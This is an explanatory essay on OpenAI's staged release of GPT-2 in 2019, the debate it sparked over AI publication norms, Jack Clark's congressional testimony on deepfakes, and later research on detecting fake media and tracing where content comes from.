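# Jack Clark's 2019 deepfakes testimony and GPT-2's staged release as a precedent

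## GPT-2 and OpenAI's decision to withhold it, February to May 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. The laboratory published the smallest of the model's four versions and withheld the other three because it feared people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released them one at a time between May and November. In June, when two were still private, OpenAI's policy director Jack Clark told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the gradual release was an attempt to create new norms for publishing AI research.

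People disagree about whether GPT-2 was dangerous. They also disagree about whether OpenAI's way of releasing it set a useful example, which is a separate question because the release could have done so even if the model was harmless.

### What OpenAI had built

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on one task: given all the previous words in a text, predict the next. The technical paper, by Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, expresses the probability of a whole text x as the product of such predictions:

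p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Here sᵢ is the i-th word or piece of a word. A program that has learned these probabilities can also generate text by drawing a likely next word, adding it to the text, and repeating.

Radford and colleagues hoped that a model that predicted web pages well enough would learn to do some tasks, such as translation, as well as write fluent prose. Web pages contain incidental examples of many tasks, as when an English article quotes a French phrase and then translates it. To get varied pages of decent quality, they collected links that Reddit users had posted and that had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of other users' approval. After they cleaned the data and removed Wikipedia pages, about 8 million documents remained, or 40GB of text.

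OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Their trained values are called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI at first miscounted the parameters, as it acknowledged in a note in its *gpt-2* code repository, so each model goes by two names. The corrected figure for the largest model comes from OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* of August 2019.

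| Parameters as first reported | Corrected count | Layers | Access at the end of May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 12 | Public since February |
| 345M | 355M | 24 | Public since May |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | Selected partners only |
| 1,542M ("1.5B") | 1,558M | 48 | Selected partners only |

Larger versions of GPT-2 performed noticeably better. One test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage that a person can complete only after reading at least about 50 words of context. It is usually scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The four models, from smallest to largest, scored 35.1, 15.6, 10.9 and 8.6. The previous record was about 99, and people score between 1 and 2.

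In February 2019, OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 and withheld the larger ones. The released version was the same size as the original GPT, which OpenAI had published in 2018.

OpenAI gave a mixed account of GPT-2's writing in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post that announced the model. It reported that samples felt close to human quality and stayed coherent for a page or more, but that getting a good one usually took a few tries. On subjects covered heavily in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, about half the samples were reasonable. On technical or esoteric subjects, the model could do badly. It repeated itself, switched topic for no reason and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI also trained it further on Amazon reviews, and could then have it write reviews for a chosen star rating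 and product category.

### The norm it broke

Publication norms are researchers' shared expectations about what to publish, when and in what form. In AI, the norm was to release the paper, the code and the trained model together. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, explains why. The code lets other people rerun the experiment. The best description of a model is the model itself, so researchers also share its weights, which let other scientists check that it performs as its makers report. As a side effect, anyone else can download the model and use it.

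The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out that Google had followed the norm of open release only months earlier with its language model BERT, which led to a wave of new research. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and magazine editor, wrote in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that no AI laboratory had before refused to open-source its work in the name of safety.

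### The post of 14 February

OpenAI listed four ways people might misuse a model like GPT-2: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. None of these was a new kind of harm, but OpenAI worried that text generators, together with existing tools for faking images, audio and video, were making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper.

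OpenAI published the paper, the 117M model and the code for sampling from it, but withheld the three larger models, the training code and the dataset.

OpenAI cited its Charter, a statement of commitments from the year before, as the principle behind its decision. In the Charter it had promised to provide public goods, which "today" included publishing most of its research. In the same sentence it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. In its February post, OpenAI quoted only the prediction and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case of it. The passage shows that OpenAI's caution predated the GPT-2 decision, but it is a forecast and includes no test for deciding which work to hold back.

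OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated how to publish work with obvious potential for misuse, and OpenAI expected that AI researchers would need to do the same. It also asked governments to monitor the spread of AI and measure its progress, so that later decisions could be based on better evidence.

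OpenAI also conceded that some researchers could rebuild the model and publish it. It said withholding the model would only limit how many organisations could do so at first, and give the field more time for discussion. Both claims are modest and could be checked against later events, by looking at how many groups could afford to copy GPT-2 and whether anyone used the extra time.

### "Too dangerous to release"

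In its February post, OpenAI expressed "concerns about malicious applications" and admitted doubt about its decision. It did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" there, though people often attribute that phrase to OpenAI.

The claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release came from the press. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), published in *The Independent* a day after the announcement, reported that the software's makers considered it too dangerous to make public, but the OpenAI statements quoted in the article do not go that far. According to a later piece in The Next Web, *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI had not meant journalists to think that it was withholding a model known to be dangerous. It was not sure that the model was safe, and it was concerned about text generators in general.

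OpenAI still did a good deal to encourage the headline. It briefed selected journalists under embargo and let a few of them use the full version of GPT-2. Its email to them was half about the model and half about the ethics of releasing models at all. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that, to Gardner's knowledge, no researchers had seen the full version. The misquotation matters because claiming to know that the model is dangerous requires different evidence from claiming that danger cannot be ruled out, and critics who attacked the first claim did not always address the second.

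### Objections and defences

Many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as a bid for attention and as harmful to academic openness, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, a retrospective on 2019 from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. But people in AI policy were mostly pleased that someone had started to address publication norms, even if this model was not especially risky.

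Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, addressed the charge of hype in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. He granted that a non-profit gains from publicity and that outsiders could not know OpenAI's motives. But he argued that the questions deserved an answer regardless, because researchers would eventually build something that people could seriously misuse.

EFF's stronger objection was that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks instead of a rigorous risk assessment. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how capable the model was, EFF argued, and independent researchers could neither test the supposed dangers nor look for ways to reduce them, while powerful actors could build their own copy. This criticism of the February post is hard to answer. OpenAI had shown that GPT-2 wrote well, but had not estimated how much cheaper a disinformation campaign would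 become. OpenAI staff later acknowledged in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) that they had been unsure how to characterise that risk.

Zhang thought that none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for direct misuse. The showpiece, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, describes the animals as having one horn and then four, and its absurd prompt makes the absurd writing harder to notice. Alec Radford of OpenAI weakened part of this argument by pointing out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. Those on the correct page were much closer in quality to the selected stories, and Zhang corrected the article.

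Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that it was a mistake to focus on long, consistent articles. Zelikman's example was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Fake comments had flooded the US telecoms regulator during its decision on net neutrality, but they were recognizable because they followed nearly identical templates. GPT-2 could generate any number of short, varied comments on any subject, and a three-sentence comment has little room to contradict itself. This seems the better account of the risk in 2019, though it was a prediction and Zelikman had no actual case to cite.

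Zhang's main argument, which did not depend on GPT-2's quality, rested on a distinction between destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, Zhang argued, because knowing about a bomb protects nobody from it. A deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know it exists. Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because the public trusted photographs, and Photoshop has done little damage because people no longer trust them. On this view, the remedy for GPT-2 would be to make its powers as widely known as possible.

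Zelikman doubted that people could adapt to fake text so easily, since they rely on written and spoken language to tell each other almost everything. If comments from machines and humans look alike, forums have to verify their users and lose anonymity, or people retreat into small circles they already trust. Zhang's argument also has a gap, because it supports publicity more directly than it supports releasing the weights, and OpenAI had produced plenty of publicity. Zhang answered that open code reaches people a research blog never will, through the websites and artworks that others build with it.

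In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of reproducing GPT-2. The original GPT had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. Renting servers with eight processors each at $7.34 an hour would cost about $50,000, which he doubled to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error.

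Howard welcomed the delay of at least a couple of months that a $100,000 barrier would provide. But a foreign government trying to sway an election can pay that much, while the small organisations that might study the model or defend against it cannot. Zelikman conceded this, and expected a copy online within a few months whatever OpenAI did. Howard ended up undecided, because releasing the model would bring malicious use sooner, while withholding it would leave the people affected with fewer defences and less understanding.

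Critics worried at least as much about the effect on other laboratories as about the model itself. EFF argued that companies already have commercial reasons to withhold data and code, and that the expectation of openness is one of the few pressures on them to share. If a respected laboratory could abandon that expectation on its own authority, others would find it convenient to do the same. EFF also disputed OpenAI's phrase "experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the vendor has fixed it, and then publishes. No vendor can fix fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for release. Howard found the comparison with computer security more useful, because society also needs warning before a new capability arrives.

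The best argument for OpenAI's decision accepts most of this criticism. Zelikman called GPT-2 a good toy example, with real but limited consequences, on which researchers and lawmakers could practise before facing a case where mistakes would do serious harm. On that view, the decision could be worthwhile even if the model never hurt anyone, provided the practice taught the right habits. EFF and Zhang denied that it did.

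### May: a procedure gets its name

Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI faced outspoken critics in a live panel, *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*, which the TWIML podcast published on 25 February 2019. In March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, co-hosted a meeting on publication norms.

In May, OpenAI released the 345M model and, in an update to its original post, named two mechanisms for the first time. Staged release meant "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with pauses for people to study each model and for OpenAI to assess the effects of releasing it. Partnership-based sharing meant giving the 762M and 1.5B models privately to AI and security research groups that were working to prepare society for them.

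Neither term appears in the February text. OpenAI announced a partial release and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months, but did not commit to publishing anything larger. Its later accounts obscure this. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November that OpenAI had chosen a staged release process and had released the smallest model in February as part of it. The CSET account dates the announcement of a staged release to May. OpenAI may have had the plan in mind from the start, but its February post did not mention it. The February decision on its own was therefore a precedent only for withholding a model and setting a date for further discussion. The procedure that other laboratories could copy came in May.

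Critics had already asked for something similar. EFF wanted full access for academics, Zhang wanted a fixed release date, and Zelikman wanted access for non-profit institutions under contract. Partnerships partly met EFF's and Zelikman's requests, but OpenAI still set no release date.

According to the summary of terms that Solaiman and colleagues published, OpenAI's partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research, could not share it, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

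For the 345M release, OpenAI said it had considered:

- how easily various users could get coherent text out of models of different sizes
- the part that humans play in producing the text
- how likely others were to replicate and publish such a model, and how soon
- evidence of actual use, and experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe
- proofs of concept, such as the Amazon review generator
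- the strength of demand for beneficial uses
- the views of stakeholders and experts

OpenAI judged the risk of misuse to be higher for the 345M model than for the 117M model but substantially lower than for the largest, and thought that many others could already train something comparable. The last point is plausible, since Google had already released the largest BERT model, which was about the same size, although it was designed for analysing text, not writing it. OpenAI gave no weights or thresholds for its seven factors and said it remained uncertain about some of them, so another laboratory could use the list but could not work out from it when to release a model.

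Alongside the new model, OpenAI released material for people who wanted to build detectors, systems that try to tell machine-made text from human writing. It published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, including the two models it was still withholding, as well as part of the training data and a first analysis of how detectable the samples were. It promised to explain its reasoning more fully at the six-month mark, in August.

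## What Clark told the House Intelligence Committee in June 2019

Clark testified on 13 June 2019, a few weeks after the 345M release. The hearing was the committee's first on deepfakes, according to The Register's *AI is not the cause, it's an accelerant* (2019). A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The video that had alarmed Congress was cruder, using ordinary editing without AI to make Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, sound drunk. It drew millions of views on Facebook in 48 hours. YouTube deleted it, while Facebook labelled it false and slowed its spread.

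In the House Intelligence Committee's transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), chairman Adam Schiff, thinking about the 2020 presidential election, imagines a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe and a troll farm using text generators to flood social media with false news. The second scenario is close to what OpenAI feared from GPT-2.

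Three other witnesses joined Clark. David Doermann had run the Media Forensics programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, described how attackers put the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub's face into a pornographic video and published her home address. Citron also warned of a "liar's dividend", meaning that once people know about deepfakes, a wrongdoer can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute expected Russia and China to use deepfakes against American officials and troops.

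### Why Clark expected fake media to spread

Clark (2019) warned in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* that fake media would get worse and that few technical remedies would work on their own. He said people would have to distrust digital media unless it came with a sign of authenticity from a source they trusted.

Clark explained that faking mostly means converting one kind of data into another, such as one person's speech into another person's voice. Developers need the same operation to build a speech translator, and related techniques help researchers analyse health data or design bridges. Scientists would therefore keep improving the methods for good reasons, and bad actors would adopt them. He thought audio recording and photo editing had followed the same course, with expensive, complicated tools becoming cheap and simple.

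The tools were already easy to get. While preparing his statement, Clark searched online and found web pages where anyone could train a deepfake system in a browser, and many free programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. He also found paid services, but did not explore them in detail because there were so many free options. This quick search showed that a novice could find the tools, but not how many people used them or how well they worked. Four days after the hearing, Clark (2019) also reported in his newsletter, *Import AI 151*, that researchers affiliated with the United Nations had trained a model in about 13 hours, for $7.80, to imitate General Assembly speeches.

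Clark concluded that controlling the spread of AI capabilities was "difficult-by-default", because AI and software developers have strong incentives to share. He thought it was often more practical to change the systems around the technology. For example, making it harder for criminals to fake a phone number could help counter telephone scams that use cloned voices.

### His account of GPT-2

Clark wrote that while testing GPT-2 before release, OpenAI staff tried prompts in many styles and found that they could steer the output. A news-style opening tended to produce something like a news article, and a fictional one something like a children's story. They began to worry about much the same misuses that OpenAI had listed in February, including what Clark called "troll-grade propaganda" for social networks. Clark added in a footnote that OpenAI still had fairly light control over the text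 and could not reliably get coherent output.

He then admitted that OpenAI did not know how to produce systematic evidence about the threat, or how to weigh the threat against the benefit of giving scientists the model. In doing so, he largely conceded EFF's complaint that OpenAI had published no rigorous risk assessment. OpenAI decided to be cautious anyway, for two purposes that did not require GPT-2 to be dangerous. It wanted to invite researchers into a conversation about publication norms and "to generate information about the creation of such norms through ...".

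Clark gave two reasons for staged release. If OpenAI introduced the technology slowly, it could watch how people used it and how it spread, and revise its view of the threat. It would also be acting on a value, gradual release, that he wanted other researchers to consider. He described staged release and partnerships as prototypes of "new norms" that OpenAI was "seeking to evangelize" among AI researchers and policy specialists. He also suggested that government fund studies of how other fields, such as gene editing and nuclear research, anticipate misuse.

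Clark presented the February release as the first step of a staged release, as OpenAI did in its later accounts. He also wrote that the medium model came out after "continued evolution in the wider AI research field", so other people's progress at least partly determined how quickly OpenAI released the models.

One reason for OpenAI to hold back a model that others can rebuild is that the spread of AI, though hard to control, is a "default" that new norms might change. Clark blamed the spread on incentives within the research community, and he noted that the community had only begun to discuss responsible disclosure. Norms help to set those incentives. He ended his statement by asking how norms could change to make society safer without sacrificing scientific progress.

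Zelikman had described the release in The Gradient as a rehearsal, and that reading also helps reconcile Clark's two claims. A rehearsal needs a model that people take seriously and a few months before others catch up, but it does not need lasting control, so the claims are compatible for GPT-2. They are harder to reconcile for the dangerous system that the rehearsal is meant to prepare for. A laboratory that withholds such a system will face the same incentives, and one competitor can end the delay by publishing an equivalent. Practice will help only if most capable developers have adopted the norm by then, or if very few can afford to build such a system. Clark gave no evidence for either condition, and he proposed no way to tell whether OpenAI's evangelism was working.

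### What he proposed

Clark was not sure that detectors, which he called discriminators, could keep an advantage over generators in the long run, and he wanted researchers to find out. Developers often train a generator to fool a detector, so a better detector can lead to better fakes. He advised platforms to combine detectors with other signals, such as whether the account that posted a video behaved like a bot. He also asked for long-term public funding because any single technique would eventually stop working.

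Clark proposed provenance records for genuine material. A platform could confirm that a picture came straight from a phone's sensors, and editing software could log every change. When a platform could not tell where something came from, it would attach a prominent label such as "information provenance unknown". He also suggested that platforms and news organisations privately train large generators and detectors and share them with one another to anticipate new kinds of fakery. He headed this proposal "Large Models with Staged Release", though he described private sharing with no stages.

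Clark's main request to government was for measurement. Nobody knew how good different systems were at making fakes, or how well existing tools could catch them. He wanted government to bring academics and companies together to agree on standard measures, and to hire its own specialists to track progress. AI measurement and forecasting had also been one of three main topics in his written testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2018. Thirteen days after the deepfakes hearing, in written testimony to the House Science Committee (2019), he asked for the equivalent of a publicly funded weather forecasting service for AI, and for more measurement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He did not mention GPT-2 there. He said he was being blunt because OpenAI sold no commercial products, so regulation could not hurt its business.

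He also asked the Intelligence Committee for public education, citing a free online course from Finland. None of his proposals would have required a laboratory to withhold a model or release it in stages. He suspected that large-scale regulation would become necessary as the technology evolved, but thought the immediate need was to give people better information.

Clark supported the proposals with an informal survey, a Google Form he had posted on Twitter. About 25 people from industry, academia, journalism and other professions replied. Common themes were that fake media was as much a media problem as a technical one, that government should not regulate basic AI research, and that society should invest in authentication and explore watermarks (hidden marks that a generator puts in its output). Clark did not say how many respondents held each view. The respondents had volunteered, and some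 worked in the field they did not want regulated, so the survey is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence of what AI researchers thought.

### What the committee heard

In his spoken opening statement, Clark covered shared detection tools, funding, measurement and education, and gave norms one short paragraph. He told the committee that OpenAI had been "thinking about different ways to release or talk about the technology", and that this was challenging because science depends on openness. He did not name GPT-2, staged release or partnerships, and nobody else named GPT-2 during the hearing, which lasted over two hours. His written statement gave the full account, but members who only listened would not have learned that OpenAI was trying to set a precedent.

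Clark finished by calling AI "an accelerant" to an old problem. In a statement submitted for the record, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes*, R Street Institute researcher Westling (2019) also observed that deception was not new. The Register, where Clark had once worked, took its headline from the accelerant remark and did not mention release norms.

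Representative Chris Stewart came closest to the subject when he asked whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open-source. Doermann answered that DARPA had deliberately made the Media Forensics programme open, even though adversaries might learn from it, because they would learn anyway and users needed the tools. He concluded that "these types of things" should be open-source. Stewart accepted this somewhat hesitantly, mainly because he agreed that adversaries would get access regardless.

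Media Forensics was a detection programme, and Doermann was speaking largely about detection tools. But he added that deepfake makers use the same deep-learning technology, which blurs the distinction between tools for detecting deepfakes and tools for making them. Packt Hub, a technology news site, then listed among the hearing's recommendations that developers should open-source the algorithms for making deepfakes. Doermann did not clearly go that far. Publishing a detector carries different risks from publishing a generator, even if the two share techniques. Clark had written about the choice of what to publish, but he did not join the exchange.

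Clark returned to measurement twice during questioning. He told the committee that inventors all think they are the Wright brothers and struggle to foresee the effects of what they build, so some third party should track the technology. He later pointed out that researchers publish the basic techniques openly, which makes it easy to measure the rate of improvement and forecast from it. When a member asked whether ordinary people would one day be able to get deepfake software off the shelf, Clark replied that they already could.

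Clark thought platform companies were "groping in the dark" and should share their policies and move towards a common standard. He doubted that government could control online speech by regulating platforms, because people would quickly set up new ones to evade the rules. Platforms could instead authenticate users and content, and hold users responsible for some of what they posted. To keep party politics out of decisions about what was fake, he suggested open technical standards, developed mainly by academics, that other scientists could inspect.

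Clark, who had been a journalist for seven or eight years, warned that fact-checking is slow and expensive and that few news organisations could afford more of it without outside funding. He expected that only a tiny minority of the people who had seen the Pelosi video would ever learn it was doctored.

### How the forecasts and proposals have held up

Clark was right that fakes would become more convincing. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed student volunteers silent five-second clips of one person speaking, some real and some from recent video generators. The students recognised only 52.6% of the fakes overall. For one generator, they recognised 25.2% of the fakes, but they also mistook 24.0% of real clips for fakes, so they apparently could not tell that generator's clips from real ones.

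Shykula and colleagues also tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of face manipulations. The best had an AUC of 69.7%, which is the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. Guessing would score 50%. When they retrained that detector on clips from one newer generator, it scored at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators, but training it on clips from a different generator lowered its average score. Detectors can catch up, but only if someone keeps retraining them on the right examples, so Clark's question about who has the long-run advantage is still open.

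Results on fakes that people actually shared online are mixed. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, used 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfake incidents, which also includes some genuine items:

| Type of detector | Best AUC, images | Best AUC, videos |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 75% | 74% |
| From a DARPA programme | 57% | 66% |
| Commercial | 96% | 78% |
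| GPT-5, a general-purpose OpenAI model | 97% | 85% |

All three commercial tools were less accurate on video than labeling every video fake, which does well here because most of the videos were fake. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models such as GPT-5 may benefit from being able to look up information. If so, that supports Clark's advice to combine detectors with other evidence.

Other tests also found that detectors do worse on deepfakes from the internet than in the laboratory. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on a collection of deepfakes that circulated in 2024. On the same collection, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, got 81% from a simple open-source method by tuning it better, against 82% for the best commercial product. Some of the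 weakness of free detectors therefore comes from poor set-up. But fakes also lose telltale traces as people share them. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, found that ordinary image compression can make detectors significantly worse. Doermann had warned the committee about this in 2019.

Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a major national election in 2024. Raza limits the claim to video because a fake audio recording before Slovakia's 2023 election is a possible counterexample. The greatest harms came from sexual images of private individuals, often made by people they knew, and from scams using cloned voices. Yet 71% of the detection papers that addressed a specific threat concerned videos of public figures. The incident data come from several incomplete sources, but they suggest that Citron's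 account of Ayyub was a better guide to the following years than Schiff's election scenarios. Clark's passing example of a cloned voice on the telephone also held up better than his worry about public-opinion campaigns.

Companies have since built something close to the provenance records Clark described. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for attaching signed data to a file. The data records which camera took a picture, which software edited it and whether AI was involved, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026). TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). In October the British government announced a trial of the standard on some of its own material, in Government Communications'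 *Content Credentials*.

A trial and a new committee seat suggest growing support, but not universal use. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VendorBench-100* that such schemes depend on voluntary adoption and cannot help with unmarked content or generators whose makers decline to take part. Lin and colleagues add that labels could falsely reassure people that anything unlabelled is genuine. Clark's "provenance unknown" label would have avoided that problem by marking everything the platform could not verify.

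Some labelling is now compulsory. Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content* lists transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, a California disclosure law, state laws on election deepfakes, and the policies of YouTube, Meta and TikTok. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) says the EU rules led Anthropic to watermark its models' text. Masnick also passes on a warning from WITNESS, a human-rights group whose recommendations Clark had cited in 2019, about a risk Clark had not discussed. If a filmmaker gives her name when she installs editing software, the provenance data might identify her when she later sends a reporter anonymous footage.

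The US government now has a body for the kind of measurement Clark wanted. NIST hosts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and Lin and colleagues note that it has stressed the need to detect synthetic media. Other countries have AI safety institutes too. But researchers at universities and companies produced the detection results above, using different datasets and measures, so there is still no regular official series of the sort Clark compared to weather forecasting.

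Public funding for detection has been less steady than Clark hoped. The three government detectors that did badly in Lin and colleagues' test came from Semantic Forensics, a DARPA programme that has since ended. Lin and colleagues think that the tools may no longer receive updates and that detectors a few years old are already largely obsolete.

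## What the staged release had shown by November 2019

OpenAI released the 774M model in August 2019 and the full 1.5B model in November, and published findings each time. In August, it planned to release the 1.5B model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change that plan. It did not specify how serious the findings or misuse would have to be.

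Four universities were studying the 774M and 1.5B models as OpenAI's partners. Cornell tested whether readers believed GPT-2's articles, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at what extremists could do with the model. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detection and the University of Oregon on tests for bias. OpenAI negotiated each contract in detail and limited its own liability but not the partner's. In a technical report that OpenAI published in August and expanded in November, Solaiman and colleagues suggested that a better system might vet a research group once and then give it several models on the same terms.

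### Whether readers believed the articles

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article from its opening paragraphs. A person then picked the most readable few of about 20 attempts. According to figures OpenAI gave in August, 72% of one group of readers found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles. Solaiman and colleagues later broke the results down by model. Readers found the 355M model's articles credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models scored around 75%, which was statistically similar to the score for real articles.

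Because people selected the outputs, this tested GPT-2 working with an editor. That is reasonably close to how a propaganda office would use it, but it shows little about what the model could do unattended. The selection also hides differences between the models, because the editor discards the worst outputs.

For a second test, Kreps and McCain replaced the editor with a program that only removed stray text such as advertisements. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and converted the total to a 1-to-10 scale. The 355M model averaged 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91.

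The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it to become so with more readers. The gap was also small, at 0.19, which is equivalent to about one reader in five giving one extra point on one of the three questions. Still, 19 of the 1.5B model's 200 readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model.

Readers often explained mistakes away, and some who noticed errors or missing sources still called a story credible because it sounded plausible. But one reader objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Nobody suggested that a machine had written the text, although readers were asked only why they found it credible or not.

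OpenAI drew different lessons from the two tests. In August it wrote that the results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it wrote that the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the 1.5B model. The second argument is reasonable, but it works only because the 774M model was already public. A laboratory that compares each model only with the last one can justify releasing almost anything if the steps are small enough. The increase from the 355M model to the 1.5B model was 0.84, which was significant.

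### Extremist text and the search for misuse

The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, fine-tuned four versions of GPT-2, training each one further on a different set of texts: white-supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist works. They generated about 50 passages from each version, all starting from the same phrase about the greatest danger facing the world.

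Each version quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and software that sorted the passages by topic separated the ideologies fairly cleanly. But the white-supremacist version produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one manifesto set out its opponents' arguments to rebut them. The study showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda that roughly matched a given ideology. It did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anyone, and the researchers had yet to run a planned survey on whether people could tell it from real propaganda.

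OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or actual cases. In November it concluded that "we've seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. By then the 774M model had been public for over two months, and readers in Cornell's study had trusted its text almost as much as the largest model's. The absence of known cases is therefore some evidence that the danger was modest, but it is weak evidence, because competent propagandists hide their methods and fake text was hard to spot.

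Solaiman and colleagues thought that staged release would mainly affect attackers of low or moderate ability. This matches Howard's objection in February that a foreign government could pay for its own model.

OpenAI also examined GPT-2 for bias by reading at least 100 outputs for each of several prompts. For example, the model usually described "the criminal" as a man and associated "God" with Christianity. The two largest models did not differ significantly in gender, racial or religious bias. OpenAI published the weights with a model card, a short document describing such problems.

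### Why 95% accuracy was not enough

In November OpenAI released a detector that recognised the 1.5B model's text with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI had trained RoBERTa, a language model suited to analysing text, to distinguish GPT-2's output from human-written web pages. But in August it had estimated that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

The difference matters because people write most of the posts on a typical site. OpenAI tested its detector on 5,000 human texts and 5,000 synthetic ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives one million posts, that 1% of them are synthetic, and that the detector is equally accurate on both kinds.

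| | 95% accuracy | 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic posts flagged, out of 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 |
| Human posts wrongly flagged, out of 990,000 | 49,500 | 990 |
| Share of flagged posts that are synthetic | 16% | 91% |

At 95% accuracy, the detector finds nearly all the fakes, but about five in six of the posts it flags come from real people, and a platform that deleted every flagged post would delete those too.

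Detection is also harder outside the laboratory. OpenAI tested its detector on passages of several hundred words, and accuracy passed 90% only once a passage reached about 70 words. This makes the short fake comments that Zelikman had worried about harder to catch. Accuracy also depended on the sampling method, the rule a program uses to choose among likely next words. Detectors trained on text from one method sometimes did no better than guessing on text from another, although training on a mixture helped. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier, simpler detector fell to 76%.

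The Middlebury group found one more hopeful result when they tested their extremist passages on the detector built into GROVER, a rival text generator. The detector missed most of the passages but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. In the table, false alarms are the main problem, so a detector that rarely raises them can be useful even if it misses a lot. If it flagged only one or two per cent of the posts from a single network of accounts, an investigator would have reason to be suspicious. The sample was small, so the idea still needed testing.

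Solaiman and colleagues recommended combining detectors with human judgment and with metadata, such as how quickly an account produces text or how many accounts share an IP address. In June, Clark had given Congress much the same advice.

### How much time the delay bought

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The delay gave Cornell, Middlebury and the detection researchers some months to work before the full model was public, though it did not necessarily keep such a model out of other hands for that long.

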